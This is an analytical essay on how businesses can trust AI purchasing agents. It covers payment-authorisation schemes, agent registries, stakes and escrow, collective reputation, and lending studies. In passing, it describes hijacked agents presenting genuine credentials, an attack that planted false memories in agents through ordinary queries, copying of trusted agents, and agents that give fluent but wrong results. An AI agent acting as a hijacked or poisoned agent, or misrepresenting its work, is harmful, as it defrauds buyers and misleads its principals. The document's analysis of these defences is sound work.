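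An agent that works across several networks may have to go through this more than once. The payments company Ant International (2026) announced in September that it would work with Visa and Mastercard on shared principles. The three companies plan to link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business, assess it against common security and behavioural requirements, and monitor its transactions. Each network would still decide for itself whom to accept.

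#### The principal's permission

An agent may spend money without permission even if its operator is well known. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification developed with Google, addresses this with a chain of three signatures. For example, someone might tell an agent to buy a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop.

1. A credential provider, such as the card issuer, signs a statement that ties the shopper's identity to a key on the shopper's device. It lasts about a year.
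2. The shopper uses that key to sign the limits on the purchase, and names the agent's key as the one allowed to act within them. This permission lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent chooses the goods and signs two records that last about five minutes, one of the payment for the card network and one of the basket for the shop. Both contain the same code, calculated from the basket, so the agent cannot show the network one purchase and the shop another.

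Software can enforce the limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information. An agent could therefore spend $290 on the wrong size of racket at the right shop and pass every check. The specification also doesn't cover dispute resolution, so the signatures are evidence of what the shopper allowed but don't settle who should pay for a mistake.

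Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records similar permissions as "mandates". Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that one mandate covers what to buy and another covers how to pay. Each mandate starts open, listing the user's conditions, and closes once the basket and price are final. Google and Mastercard have contributed both designs to the FIDO Alliance, which announced in April that they would be the starting point for common standards (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

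#### Limits and a receipt

A hijacked agent can present a genuine signature and permission, so Loosemore also wants the organisation that receives a request to set its own limits, such as a spending cap, and to ask the principal for fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible. The organisation refuses a request that fails any check and gives a reason. If the request passes, the principal gets a receipt, which they can use to challenge what the agent did.

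J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, has tested a business version with Hyundai Card, a South Korean credit card company. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro account in Frankfurt and could ask for currency trades under a mandate the company had signed. Daly reports that Kinexys' agent first verified the other agent's identity and authority, and checked the request against the mandate. It could then make the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it.

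| Scheme | What it checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa has approved the agent and the request is genuine and recent | Whether the agent chooses well or its operator treats trading partners fairly |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | That the payment is within limits the user signed | Whether the goods match the user's description, and who pays in a dispute |
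| Ant International, Visa and Mastercard's joint framework | Planned: operator, certification and continuing conduct | The common requirements themselves |
| Kinexys and Hyundai Card's pilot | One known agent's identity and authority | How an agent would deal with many counterparts, which later phases will explore |

### Checking the seller

The main gap for the retailer is that these schemes check the buyer, not the seller. The retailer's agent could prove who sent it and how much it may spend, pay $40 for a clean list and still receive nothing. Birch argues that checks on businesses must work in both directions, and that a buyer's agent will need to know whether a merchant is a real business and owns the bank account being paid. An agent could make these checks on every purchase, including those where a person in a hurry might skip them.

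*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a directory that would help buyers judge whoever deployed an agent. A central root keeps a list of approved registries. A registry verifies that an applicant controls its internet domain or other identifier, then adds the registry's suffix to that identifier, so an agent from abc.com might become abc.com.atiagent.cn. When a buyer's agent searches for a skill such as data cleaning, a resolver returns matching agents and leaves out any whose registration has expired or been revoked. The buyer can then choose among three levels of authentication. The lowest confirms the agent's certificates, the next adds a public log that exposes silent changes to them, and the highest also checks them against the domain's own records.

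The prototype answered searches in 25 milliseconds on average, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. But even the highest level, like a PGP signature, confirms only identity, in this case that the agent belongs to abc.com.

Business use is also at an early stage. In a pilot by Visa and two payment-software companies, BILL and Billtrust, agents pay invoices that the buyer has approved. Daly considers such pilots far from agents choosing suppliers and negotiating terms on their own.

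Some agents will avoid KYA checks. Loosemore notes that an agent working inside a customer's own browser or phone may look exactly like the customer. A seller can only limit what such a visitor may do, but the retailer's agent can decline to buy from a seller whose deployer it cannot identify.

### Shell companies

A fraudster can set up a company as well as an agent. Birch warns that if the chain of authority starts with a shell company, the agent's credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody". Suppose forming a company and passing a registry's checks costs $200. Five $40 prepayments for work that never arrives would cover that, and any further prepayments would be profit. The retailer could win in court and still recover nothing, because the owners of a limited company are not normally liable for its debts.

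Knowing the deployer is most useful when the deployer has assets or a long-standing business to protect. A registered name or number alone doesn't show either, so a buyer can also ask for several years of accounts, proof of insurance, or the identity of the company's owners. This evidence is harder to fake, but honest new firms may not have it.

### Agents that serve many customers

A software company may rent the same purchasing agent to hundreds of shops. If one shop's agent places orders and never pays, sellers have to decide whether to blame the shop or the software company. Blaming only the shop gives the software company little reason to fix a fault in the agent. If sellers blame only the software company, dishonest shops can hide among its honest customers.

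The formula for siblings offers a way to divide the blame. When the fault lies in the model or in instructions that every customer's agent shares, sellers should be wary of all those agents. If one shop told its agent not to pay, sellers should be wary only of that shop. An identifier therefore needs to name the deployer, the principal and the configuration. The joint framework's plan to link each agent to an operator, a cardholder *or* a business would not provide all this if one of the three were enough. The problem is worse where a platform registers agents for customers it has barely checked, because sellers then learn little about any of those customers from the platform's name.

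### Privacy

If every agent carries its principal's name, sellers can build up a history of what each person or firm buys. A retailer's purchases could show a rival that the retailer was about to enter a new market. Birch says a merchant should receive only the facts a sale requires, such as that the customer is a real person over 18 who agreed to the purchase. Birch also says European data protection law forbids the merchant to know everything about the customer. Verifiable Intent supports this with selective disclosure. According to Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, each party receives the minimum it needs, and others can verify further details if there is a dispute.

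A deployer that can hide its name from buyers can also hide its past conduct. As a compromise, a registry could record the deployer's legal name and give buyers a permanent pseudonym, which the deployer could not replace after a fraud. Buyers could then recognize a deployer that had cheated before without learning its legal name, and a court could order the registry to disclose that name. However, the registry would hold a valuable and sensitive list, and it could keep agents out of the market by refusing to register them.

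### Honest customers of a disgraced platform

Judging agents by the company or platform behind them can be unfair to those that had no part in its misconduct. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), by the economist Jean Tirole, models how such unfairness can last. Each member of a group meets a new trading partner in each period. Some members are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat when it pays. The partner knows the group's name but sees each member's past only imperfectly, so some cheats appear to have clean records. The partner can offer the member either valuable work that requires trust or less valuable work that is safer to give to a cheat.

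One member's conduct barely affects a large group's reputation, so an opportunist has no reason to behave well to protect it. But the group's reputation still affects how opportunists behave, because it determines what a clean record is worth. If partners trust the group, they give valuable work to any member whose record looks clean, so opportunists have a reason to keep theirs that way. If partners distrust the group, even a clean record brings only lesser work, and opportunists may as well cheat.

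Suppose a platform hosts 100 sellers' agents. 35 of the sellers are always honest, 5 always cheat and 60 are opportunists, and half of those who have cheated still have clean records. While the opportunists stay honest, about 2.6% of sellers with clean records are cheats, well below the retailer's 9.1% limit. Then a flaw in the platform's payment system makes cheating very tempting for a month. All the opportunists start cheating and continue afterwards because their records are already at risk. Now 48% of the sellers with clean records are cheats, and the retailer stops paying any of the platform's sellers in advance.

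Suppose also that a tenth of the sellers leave each month, and newcomers replace them in the original proportions. Even if every opportunist among the newcomers behaved well, it would take 16 months for the share of cheats to fall below 9.1%. Fewer than one in five sellers who joined just after the scandal would still be there to benefit. Most opportunists would therefore do better to cheat on whatever small jobs they could get. By the time the original culprits have gone, newcomers are cheating in their place, and buyers are right to keep distrusting the platform.

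Tirole proved that a single burst of cheating can trap a group in this way, and that a short clean-up campaign may then fail where a longer one would succeed. This trap is more dangerous for a platform with many independent customers than for a company that runs all its own agents. Such a company can replace the faulty model or instructions everywhere at once, and it gets the full benefit of a better reputation. It still has to convince buyers that it has made the change, and identifiers that show an agent's configuration can help with that.

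Honest sellers on a disgraced platform can still get hired if buyers can see their individual records clearly. If records exposed 95% of the cheats instead of half, cheats would make up only 8.5% of the sellers with clean records, even right after the scandal, and the retailer could keep hiring from that group.

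## The case for judging each agent on its own record and guarantees

People who want buyers to judge each agent individually would rely on clear records of its work and guarantees that cost the seller money if it cheats. They argue that this is fairer, because a buyer that refuses sellers over their associations may turn away a person or firm that has done nothing wrong. They also argue that it is practical, because escrow, stakes and tests can protect a buyer that knows nothing about a seller's connections.

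### What a refusal costs

When a buyer turns away a seller's agent, the person or firm behind that agent loses a sale. In the market with a single voucher, the retailer's agent refuses every seller without an endorsement because the chance of fraud among them is 17%, above its limit of 9.1%, even though most of them are honest.

That limit is based only on the retailer's gain of $4 from a good deal and loss of $40 from a fraud. An honest seller would also make $5 from the job. If the retailer gave this profit the same weight as its own, a good deal would be worth $9. Hiring would then make sense up to a fraud rate of 9/49, or 18.4%, so the retailer would hire from the group it now turns away.

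No buyer has a commercial reason to count the seller's $5. And if every buyer consults the same source of endorsements, an honest seller without an endorsement loses every sale and any chance to build a record that would prove the buyers wrong.

### Which group to compare an agent with

A buyer can estimate the chance that a seller will cheat by looking at how often similar sellers have cheated. Statisticians call those similar sellers the reference class. Suppose that 12% of sellers on a platform cheat, as do 3% of agents deployed by data companies and 20% of agents less than a month old. A data company's new agent on that platform belongs to all three groups. The buyer would hire the agent if it used the 3% rate, but not if it used either of the others. It could look only at sellers that belong to all three groups, but there may be only four of them, too few to give a reliable rate.

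*Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson, 2001) discusses the case of Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian whom customs officers caught with 427 grams of heroin at New York's Kennedy airport. The court concluded that he had made seven earlier trips. His sentence depended on how much he had carried in total, so the prosecution estimated the total from the amounts that other Nigerian smugglers had carried through the same airport. But Shonubi also belonged to many other groups, such as toll collectors, and the statistics could not show which group was the right one to use.

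The legal essay *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* warns that the freedom to choose a grouping makes statistics open to manipulation. A platform that wanted to keep out a rival's agents could pick the grouping that made them look worst. The essay proposes choosing between groupings with the methods statisticians use to choose between models.

Combining many features into a trust score does not remove the difficulty. Suppose that on every platform, 10% of the sellers with a risk score of 10% cheat, so the score is calibrated for each platform. Half of those sellers might still run a model whose agents cheat 2% of the time, and the other half a model whose agents cheat 18% of the time. The philosopher Lily Hu argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) that because people belong to many groups, calibration cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing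 for everyone.

A marketplace that scores thousands of sellers can at least narrow the problem. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that when two models disagree about many cases, the disagreement can help to show that one of them is wrong and to improve it. The marketplace can do this by checking what the disputed sellers went on to do. Two well-tested models will therefore disagree about few sellers, though the problem remains for any seller on whom they still disagree.

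### Thomson's argument from luck

Judith Jarvis Thomson's objection applies even when everyone accepts the figures. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), she imagines that a cab swerves across the road and causes Mrs Smith to crash. Mrs Smith cannot see the cab's colour, but six out of ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. A civil court needs only to find it more likely than not that Red Cab was responsible, and the probability is 60%. Most people are still uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay. The philosopher Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments.

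Thomson thinks the number of red cabs in town lacks a causal connection to the accident. A witness's report that the cab looked red would have one, because the cab's being red would explain what the witness saw. So would evidence that Red Cab had thrown a drunken party for its drivers that evening, because the party would help explain why one of its cabs was swerving. A jury that relied on the number of red cabs might reach the right verdict, but only by luck. Thomson accepts that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics, but values the causal link because it would guarantee that the verdict was true.

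A platform's 12% rate of cheating is statistical evidence, like the number of red cabs. But if two agents share a configuration, the same instructions could explain the conduct of both. Thomson counts evidence of a common cause as individualised, so her argument is compatible with judging an agent by its siblings if they share whatever caused the misconduct.

Thomson's argument also concerns courts. She holds that how sure someone must be before acting depends on how much would be lost by acting on a false belief, compared with failing to act on a true one. A retailer that declines a $40 job does not declare anyone guilty, and it would bear the loss if it hired a fraud. Her standard is a stronger objection to a public registry that labels a seller fraudulent because of its platform, since every buyer may then act on that label.

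### Records are generalisations too

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), replies that evidence about an individual also depends on generalisations. A court believes an eyewitness because people who see something up close in good light are usually right about it. Ross likewise observes that one could estimate a witness's chance of being mistaken from a reference class of people who testify.

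Fifty clean jobs on a seller's record are likewise reassuring only because sellers with such records have usually done the next job properly. The buyer still has to decide whether to count small jobs, old jobs, or jobs the agent did with a different model.

Thomson grants that confidence in a causal claim may ultimately depend on statistics. She and Schauer disagree about whether a causal link matters beyond how probable it makes the conclusion. For a buyer that only wants to avoid losses, the link matters only if it improves the prediction.

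A better reason to think personal records are fairer is that a seller can improve its own record by doing good work but can't control what strangers on its platform do. Schauer's reply doesn't address this reason. The same reason supports guarantees, because an honest newcomer with enough money can offer one on its first day.

### Escrow and stakes

Suppose the retailer pays $1 for an escrow service that returns its $40 if nothing arrives. It then gains $3 if the seller is honest and loses $1 if the seller is a fraud that delivers nothing, so hiring makes sense as long as fewer than three-quarters of sellers are frauds. With that protection, the retailer has little need to know who vouches for the seller.

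Escrow protects less well against bad work, because someone has to decide whether the list is clean enough. A dishonest buyer could reject a good list and keep a copy. A refund also doesn't recover the addresses.

A stake can cover harm that comes to light later. If p is the chance of detection, S the stake and G the gain from cheating, then cheating does not pay when:

p × S > G

Doing no work saves the seller $35, so if buyers can prove half of such frauds, a stake of just over $70 is enough. If they can prove only a tenth, the stake has to exceed $350.

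The stake also has to cover every job on which the seller could cheat at once. If $350 backs 100 jobs, a seller that cheats on all of them saves $3,500 and can lose only $350, even if every buyer catches it. Hu and Rong (2025) point out in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that stakes work poorly when the gain from cheating exceeds the most a seller can forfeit. Stakes also fail to stop an attacker who is willing to lose money to do damage. A marketplace can handle simultaneous jobs by reserving part of the stake for each one, as credit networks reserve capacity.

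Honest sellers may lose their stakes to false findings. If this happens on a fraction f of honest jobs, the condition becomes (p − f) × S > G. With p at 10% and f at 1%, the stake has to be about $389, and an honest seller loses an average of $3.89 of its $5 profit per job this way. Hu and Rong therefore want marketplaces to define violations in advance, rely on evidence that others can reproduce, and allow appeals. They propose paying forfeited stakes to victims or to the validators who check the work. These payments would give people a reason to look for misconduct, but also to stage it.

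### Ways to detect cheating

A higher chance of detection allows a smaller stake. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* offers several ways besides customer feedback to check an agent, and recommends security in proportion to the value at risk, which is low for ordering pizza and high for medical diagnosis.

One way is for validators, who put up stakes of their own, to run the task again and compare results. Suppose that re-running the retailer's job costs $35 and always exposes a cheat, and that the seller's money is locked up for a week at a cost of 10% a year. Checking jobs at random gives these costs:

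| Share of jobs re-run | Re-running, per job | Minimum stake | Cost of locking up the stake | Total per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $3.50 | $350 | $0.67 | $4.17 |
| 1 in 20 | $1.75 | $700 | $1.35 | $3.10 |
| 1 in 50 | $0.70 | $1,750 | $3.37 | $4.07 |

Even the cheapest of these options costs about a third of the $9 that the buyer and seller gain between them. Two runs of a language model may also produce different lists even when both are done honestly, and each re-run gives the customers' addresses to another stranger.

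Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that exposure. They let a seller prove that a particular model produced a result without revealing the model or the data, but they take a lot of computing power. A trusted execution environment takes less. It is a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program it ran. If only that program can read the list, and the program cannot send data out, the retailer has some assurance that the seller did not keep the addresses.

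Hu and Rong warn that hardware flaws can undermine this assurance. They add that a proof shows only that a program ran as written, so a program written to sell addresses would pass. The retailer needs someone to inspect the program, and it has to trust the chip maker's signature, so the chip maker is in effect vouching for the proof.

The retailer can also place a small trial order, such as 200 rows with planted errors it already knows how to correct. This tests the seller's skill but not its honesty, since a dishonest seller can do a small job well to win a larger one.

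Few agents can use all of these guarantees yet. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that ERC-8004's validation registry, the part meant for independent checks, had no confirmed deployment on a main network by 13 May 2026. In August, the survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) described most work on blockchain-based trust as local protocols, proposals or isolated prototypes.

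### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong compared six bases on which one agent might trust another. They drew on the designs of A2A, AP2 and ERC-8004 and on earlier research, and ran no experiments.

| Basis | What the buyer relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Signed credentials, usually from a third party | The issuer may be careless, and conduct may change after it signs |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has verified it |
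| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what a program did | It is expensive and needs a task that someone can specify exactly |
| Stake | Money the agent would forfeit | It has no effect if misconduct goes undetected |
| Reputation | Feedback on past work | Raters can lie or collude, and newcomers have no ratings |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | The limits may also prevent useful work |

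Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough. For actions that could do serious harm, they would require proof and stake, and use reputation only to rank agents or decide which to check more often. Credentials would still help buyers find agents and identify who is responsible for them, so they do not want buyers to ignore associations altogether.

One proposal sorts actions into four tiers of risk. For reading public information (T0), an agent's own description and any credentials are enough. Small, reversible payments (T1) require signed requests and small refundable bonds. Actions with material consequences (T2) require proofs or independent validation, plus a stake or insurance that matches the worst-case loss. Life-critical work (T3) also requires human approval and institutional liability.

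The retailer's $40 payment looks like T1, but the customer list probably puts the deal in T2, because nobody can take back leaked addresses. Constraint may be the cheapest protection here. If the seller allows it, the retailer could run the seller's software on its own computers with no internet connection, so that even a dishonest seller could not get the addresses.

### Records without a stable identity

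A good record helps a buyer only if the agent they hire is the one that earned it. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that language-model agents cannot meet this condition. They list eight things reputation requires, including a persistent identity, consistent behaviour, names that are hard to replace and participants who are hurt by sanctions. They think people largely meet these requirements because each person has one lasting, recognisable body. An agent is a combination of model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of these components without changing the agent's name. Ratings stay attached to the name even though the agent's behaviour depends on these components.

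A deployer can therefore earn good ratings with a careful model and then switch to a cheap one. It can also abandon an identity with a bad reputation and start again under a new one. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's behaviour and modify the copy, which then gains trust because it resembles the original. Outsiders can also change an existing agent. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%.

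The argument weakens the case for personal records at least as much as the case for associations. An endorsement or a history of dealings also goes out of date when an agent's configuration changes. The link to a deployer lasts longer, because the company can still lose sales or pay damages after it changes its software. Hu and colleagues accept that sanctions against operators can work for those of today's agents that run on the services of identifiable companies. They expect sanctions to become harder to apply as agents delegate to other agents in long chains, and impossible when an agent has no owner.

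The critique applies less to guarantees than to records. Agents may not care about punishment, but a stake can still deter cheating if it belongs to a deployer who controls the agent's configuration and wants the money back. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, though they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation.

Hu and colleagues would have protocols limit and monitor what agents do instead of rating them afterwards. A cryptographic link would tie an agent's identity to its configuration, and any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory would reset its reputation. Software would compare the agent's actions with its declared behaviour and stop it if they differed. But an agent's memory may change with every job, so a strict rule would keep erasing its record, while a looser one would let it keep its reputation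 after some harmful changes. They leave open how fine-grained the link should be.

They also call agents' reputation scores systematically misleading, which goes further than their argument supports. They show that a record can become outdated without warning, but it would take data to establish how often this happens.

### Agents that overrate themselves

Some agents do bad work without intending to cheat. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, gives the example of a planning agent that hires another agent to summarise the indemnification clauses in a contract. The summary is fluent but misstates which party indemnifies which, and nothing in the exchange signals a problem. Mittal calls this kind of failure "confident-wrong".

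Such errors compound when agents pass work along a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time and fail independently, the final result is right only about 61% of the time (0.85³). Asking several agents to vote may not help much, since agents with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

Mittal sees adverse selection in markets such as the one for data cleaning. Mittal's solution is for agents to publish measured success rates with supporting evidence and an expiry date, for buyers to set them tasks with known answers, and for a change of model to trigger new tests. Honest advertising becomes the better choice for a weak agent when the extra cost of passing as a strong one exceeds the gain.

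In Mittal's simulation, providers who invest in reliability are right 92% of the time, and those who don't are right 55% of the time. When buyers accept every advertisement, almost no providers invest and reliability falls to 55%. When c is 1.5 times g, 58% of providers invest and buyers get about 92% reliability. A chain of five agents is then right more than 80% of the time if a check at each step catches half the errors, compared with about 5% in the unchecked market.

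Better providers account for most of that improvement. Five agents with 92% success rates would be right about 66% of the time without any checks, while five with 55% success rates would reach only 28% even with checks. Mittal chose these rates for illustration, so the simulation shows how the mechanism works but doesn't measure how reliable real agents are.

The example also doesn't match the theory, because Mittal's proofs assume that every provider knows its own quality, and the typical failure is an agent that doesn't. A penalty cannot deter a mistake that nobody knows about, but it can give the deployer a reason to test the agent before selling its work. A buyer's own test can also catch the error, whether or not the seller knows about it.

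To spread the cost of testing, Mittal suggests that independent attesters publish signed transcripts of public tests that anyone can re-run. Re-running the tests would expose an attester that invented results, but not one that chose unusually easy tests. Buyers who distrusted every attester could go back to testing agents themselves.

### Small purchases, hidden quality and new agents

Checks are hard to justify on purchases of a few cents, but the buyer also has little to lose. An agent that buys weather readings for 10 cents each can compare a few with another source and stop buying if they are wrong. Checks are harder to pay for when the price is low and the possible harm is high. Suppose the retailer's customer list would fetch $200 and there is a 2% chance of proving who leaked it. To make leaking the list unprofitable, the seller would need to put up a stake of more than $10,000 for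 a $40 job. If a leak took six months to discover, locking up that money at 10% a year would cost about $500.

Some work is difficult to check however much the buyer spends, such as advice whose results take years to appear. Mittal acknowledges that agent protocols may be unable to solve the problem of hidden quality where nobody can devise a credible test. The buyer then has to limit what the agent can do or rely on a deployer with something to lose.

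New agents have the opposite problem, because their work may be easy to check but nobody has checked it yet. A seller that cheats on one job in 11, the retailer's limit, has about a 5% chance of completing 32 jobs without cheating. A buyer relying on the record alone would need to see 32 jobs without cheating to be 95% confident that a seller cheats less often than that. If each monthly software update reset the record, a seller that did fewer than 32 jobs a month would never qualify.

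Hu and Rong would let newcomers begin with restricted access and small bonds, then take on riskier work as their records and bonds grow. They warn that large bonds favour sellers with money. An honest seller with neither a record nor savings may have to build a record through tiny jobs, unless someone who already knows its work will vouch for it.

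## Do associations predict conduct?

Economists have tested whether people's associations predict their conduct, mostly in lending, where conduct is easy to measure by whether borrowers repay on time. The evidence about AI models is newer and narrower, and concerns mistakes rather than dishonesty.

### Friends and groups on Prosper

Prosper.com, which opened in 2006, let Americans borrow from strangers. Borrowers requested unsecured three-year loans of $1,000 to $25,000, and lenders bid to fund part of each loan. Lenders could see a borrower's credit grade but not who the borrower was. Members could join groups and list one another as friends, and friends and group leaders could endorse a loan request. Endorsers owed nothing if the borrower defaulted, and lenders could not check whether a friendship existed outside the site.

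*Social Networks as Signaling Mechanisms* (Lin, Prabhala and Viswanathan, 2009; later version published in 2013 as *Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep*) examined 205,132 loan requests on Prosper from January 2007 to May 2008, of which lenders funded 16,500. The 2009 version compared borrowers with similar credit histories and counted a loan as in default once a payment was two months late. A borrower's number of friends made no difference to the risk of default. Borrowers with friends whom Prosper had verified as lenders had a 9% lower risk. The risk was 14% lower when lender friends bid on the borrower's own loan and 21% lower when their bids won. Endorsements without money had no effect. Borrowers whose friends had defaulted were more likely to default themselves.

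In *The Information Value of Online Social Networks*, Freedman and Jin (2014) used data from the same site but found that most borrowers with social ties repaid worse than similar borrowers without them. Their sample covered 293,808 requests and 25,008 loans from June 2006 to July 2008. The table gives their estimates in percentage points. The rows for group leaders show the effect of leading a group on top of the effect of belonging to one.

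| Association | Chance that lenders fund the loan | Chance of being late or in default in a given month | Yearly return to lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a group | +0.2 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| Group leader endorses but does not bid | +1.0 | No clear difference | +1.9 |
| Group leader endorses and bids | +6.2 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Friend endorses but does not bid | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Friend endorses and bids | +3.4 | −4.1 | +6.0 |

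Lenders funded only 8.5% of all requests, so even a few percentage points made a large difference to a borrower. Every kind of tie in the table helped borrowers get a loan, including those linked to worse repayment.

The two teams disagree less than their summaries suggest. Both found that a friend who put money into the loan was a good sign and that a friend's endorsement alone was not. Lin and colleagues emphasized verified friends, while Freedman and Jin gave equal attention to groups and endorsements, which were far more common. Only 4% of loans had a friend who both endorsed and bid, while 42% went to group members. Freedman and Jin also followed every loan for its full three years and counted any late payment. None of the loans Lin and colleagues studied had run that long when they wrote their draft in October 2009.

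Backing an endorsement with money makes it more credible, except when the endorser is a group leader. Until September 2007, Prosper paid a leader about $12 when a member's loan was funded, and the minimum bid was about $50. A leader could therefore make a small bid to attract other lenders and recover part of it through the reward. After Prosper ended the payments, leaders endorsed and bid on far fewer loans, and loans to group members performed better. Friends could also trade favours by endorsing and bidding on each other's loans. When they did, the loans returned 1.2 points less than loans with a one-way endorsement and bid, but still much more than loans with no social ties.

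The type of group mattered too. Among borrowers in groups, those in alumni groups were 3.7 points less likely to be late or in default in a given month, and those in groups based on a shared employer, place or personal connection were 4.7 points less likely. Borrowers in groups with fewer than 100 borrowers did better than those in groups with more than 1,000. Lin and colleagues also found lower default rates in alumni and local groups, which required members to show that they belonged. By analogy, the retailer should learn less from an agent's membership of a platform that admits any agent than from its membership of one that checks applicants. Prosper's lenders mostly failed to distinguish between groups in this way when choosing loans, though they moved away from types of loan on which they had lost money.

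Even the best association on Prosper was a modest predictor. Loans with a winning bid from a friend were about a fifth less likely to default, whereas the imaginary voucher in the market for data cleaning cut the chance of fraud by about three-quarters, from 5% to 1.3%. An endorsement as weak as the friend's bid would change the retailer's decision only about a seller whose chance of fraud was otherwise between 9.1%, the retailer's limit, and about 11.5%.

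### Screening and enforcement

A friend's bid might predict repayment for two reasons. The friend may know that the borrower is reliable, which economists call screening. Or the borrower may try harder to repay because the friend would otherwise lose money and complain, which they call enforcement. Lin and colleagues favoured the screening explanation, because friends typically supplied less than 1% of the loan and so had little reason to apply pressure.

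Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Referrals*, separated the two with an experiment at Opportunity Finance, a South African lender. Its loans averaged about $400 and usually lasted nine or ten months. Between February 2008 and July 2009, it gave 4,408 borrowers a card to pass to a friend and offered them a bonus of about $12. The experiment had two stages:

1. Before choosing a friend, some borrowers learned that they would get the bonus if the lender approved the friend's application. The others would get it only if the friend repaid on time, so they had a reason to choose someone reliable.
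2. After the lender approved a friend, it surprised half of the borrowers in each group. Half of those with an approval bonus could now earn a second bonus if the friend repaid. Half of those with a repayment bonus received it immediately, whatever the friend did next.

The second stage changed the incentive to press the friend for repayment after the choice of friend was already final. The lender approved 245 of the friends, and these are the shares of their loans that it later wrote off:

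| After approval | Bonus first promised for approval | Bonus first promised for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more to earn from repayment | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Bonus depends on repayment | 4.7% | 9.2% |

The difference between the rows measures enforcement. Across both columns, write-offs were about 10 percentage points lower when the referring borrower still had a bonus to earn. Bryan and colleagues doubt that borrowers simply passed the $12 bonus on, because the lender saved several times that amount. They think social pressure caused much of the reduction. This weakens Lin and colleagues' argument, since a stake of only 3% of the loan was enough to make South African borrowers press their friends to repay.

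The difference between the columns measures screening. When people chose a friend with repayment in mind, the friends' write-off rate was about 4 percentage points higher. But with so few loans, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points lower to 12 points higher, so the experiment cannot rule out a useful amount of screening.

The borrowers did seem to try. Those with a repayment bonus referred fewer relatives and more colleagues and fellow churchgoers. The lender also approved 55% of referred applicants, compared with about 23% of those who came without a referral. Either the borrowers recognised creditworthy friends, or people with good credit tend to have friends with good credit. Either way, the lender could already see most of this in the credit scores. Bryan and colleagues mention Beaman and Magruder's hiring experiment in India, in which people picked out more productive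 workers when they had a reason to.

The retailer's agent usually has nothing as good as a credit score for a seller it has just found in a directory. A voucher's private knowledge could therefore be more useful to the agent than to the South African lender, but the experiment gives no direct evidence of this.

### Borrowers who guarantee one another

Some small lenders go further and make borrowers guarantee one another's loans. Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus individual liability*, tested how much the guarantee itself contributes to repayment. They worked with Green Bank, which lent to women with small businesses in the Philippines. Borrowers made their payments in front of one another at weekly meetings, and if one failed to pay, the other four members of her group had to cover the debt.

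In the first trial, the bank randomly chose 80 of its 169 lending centres on the island of Leyte and removed the guarantee there, but kept the weekly meetings. Default did not rise over the next three years. Existing clients had left an average of only 0.2% of the balance unpaid when a loan fell due, and this hardly changed. The result was the same for loans that borrowers had taken out with the guarantee and repaid without it. Any screening due to the guarantee had already happened when those loans were made, so removing it could only affect enforcement.

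Borrowers did monitor one another less once they were no longer liable. Among borrowers with weak social ties to their group, those who were no longer liable also had more trouble repaying than those whose groups kept the guarantee. But the converted centres attracted more clients, with nearly three more active accounts than the average of about 15.

The second trial covered 124 villages that the bank was considering for expansion. It randomly assigned them to loans with a guarantee, loans without one, or loans with a guarantee that ended after the first loan. Default rates did not differ measurably between the three groups. But loan officers were more reluctant to open centres where nobody guaranteed the loans, so the bank lent in only 68 of the villages.

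These results seem to conflict with the South African ones, where a small incentive for a friend made a large difference. Giné and Karlan suggest that the weekly meetings may already have created enough pressure, so the guarantee added nothing. The South African borrowers had no such meetings, and a bonus gave their friends a reason to press them. Prosper had neither meetings nor guarantees, which may be why an endorsement there meant little unless the endorser also lent money.

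Guarantees can also spread a default. Giné and Karlan describe a study of a fatwa, issued by a Muslim organisation, that forced Muslim borrowers to stop repaying small loans. In 80% of credit groups, either everyone repaid or nobody did, compared with 20% of neighbourhoods. Some borrowers who would have repaid their own loans probably gave up when they also had to cover their neighbours'. A marketplace that made sellers' agents guarantee one another could have the same problem if several failed together.

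### The Maghribi traders

The most famous example of enforcement by a whole community is that of the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports to sell their goods. An agent could keep the goods or lie about the price, and the merchant would struggle to prove it. According to *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989), the traders solved this by forming a coalition whose members would refuse to employ an agent who had cheated any of them. An agent who cheated one merchant therefore risked losing work from all of them.

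If this account is right, coalition membership predicted honesty because members had more business to lose, even if they were no more honest by nature than anyone else. Greif's evidence comes from letters and other papers that survived in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. In one case, Greif reports, merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, after he was accused of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money.

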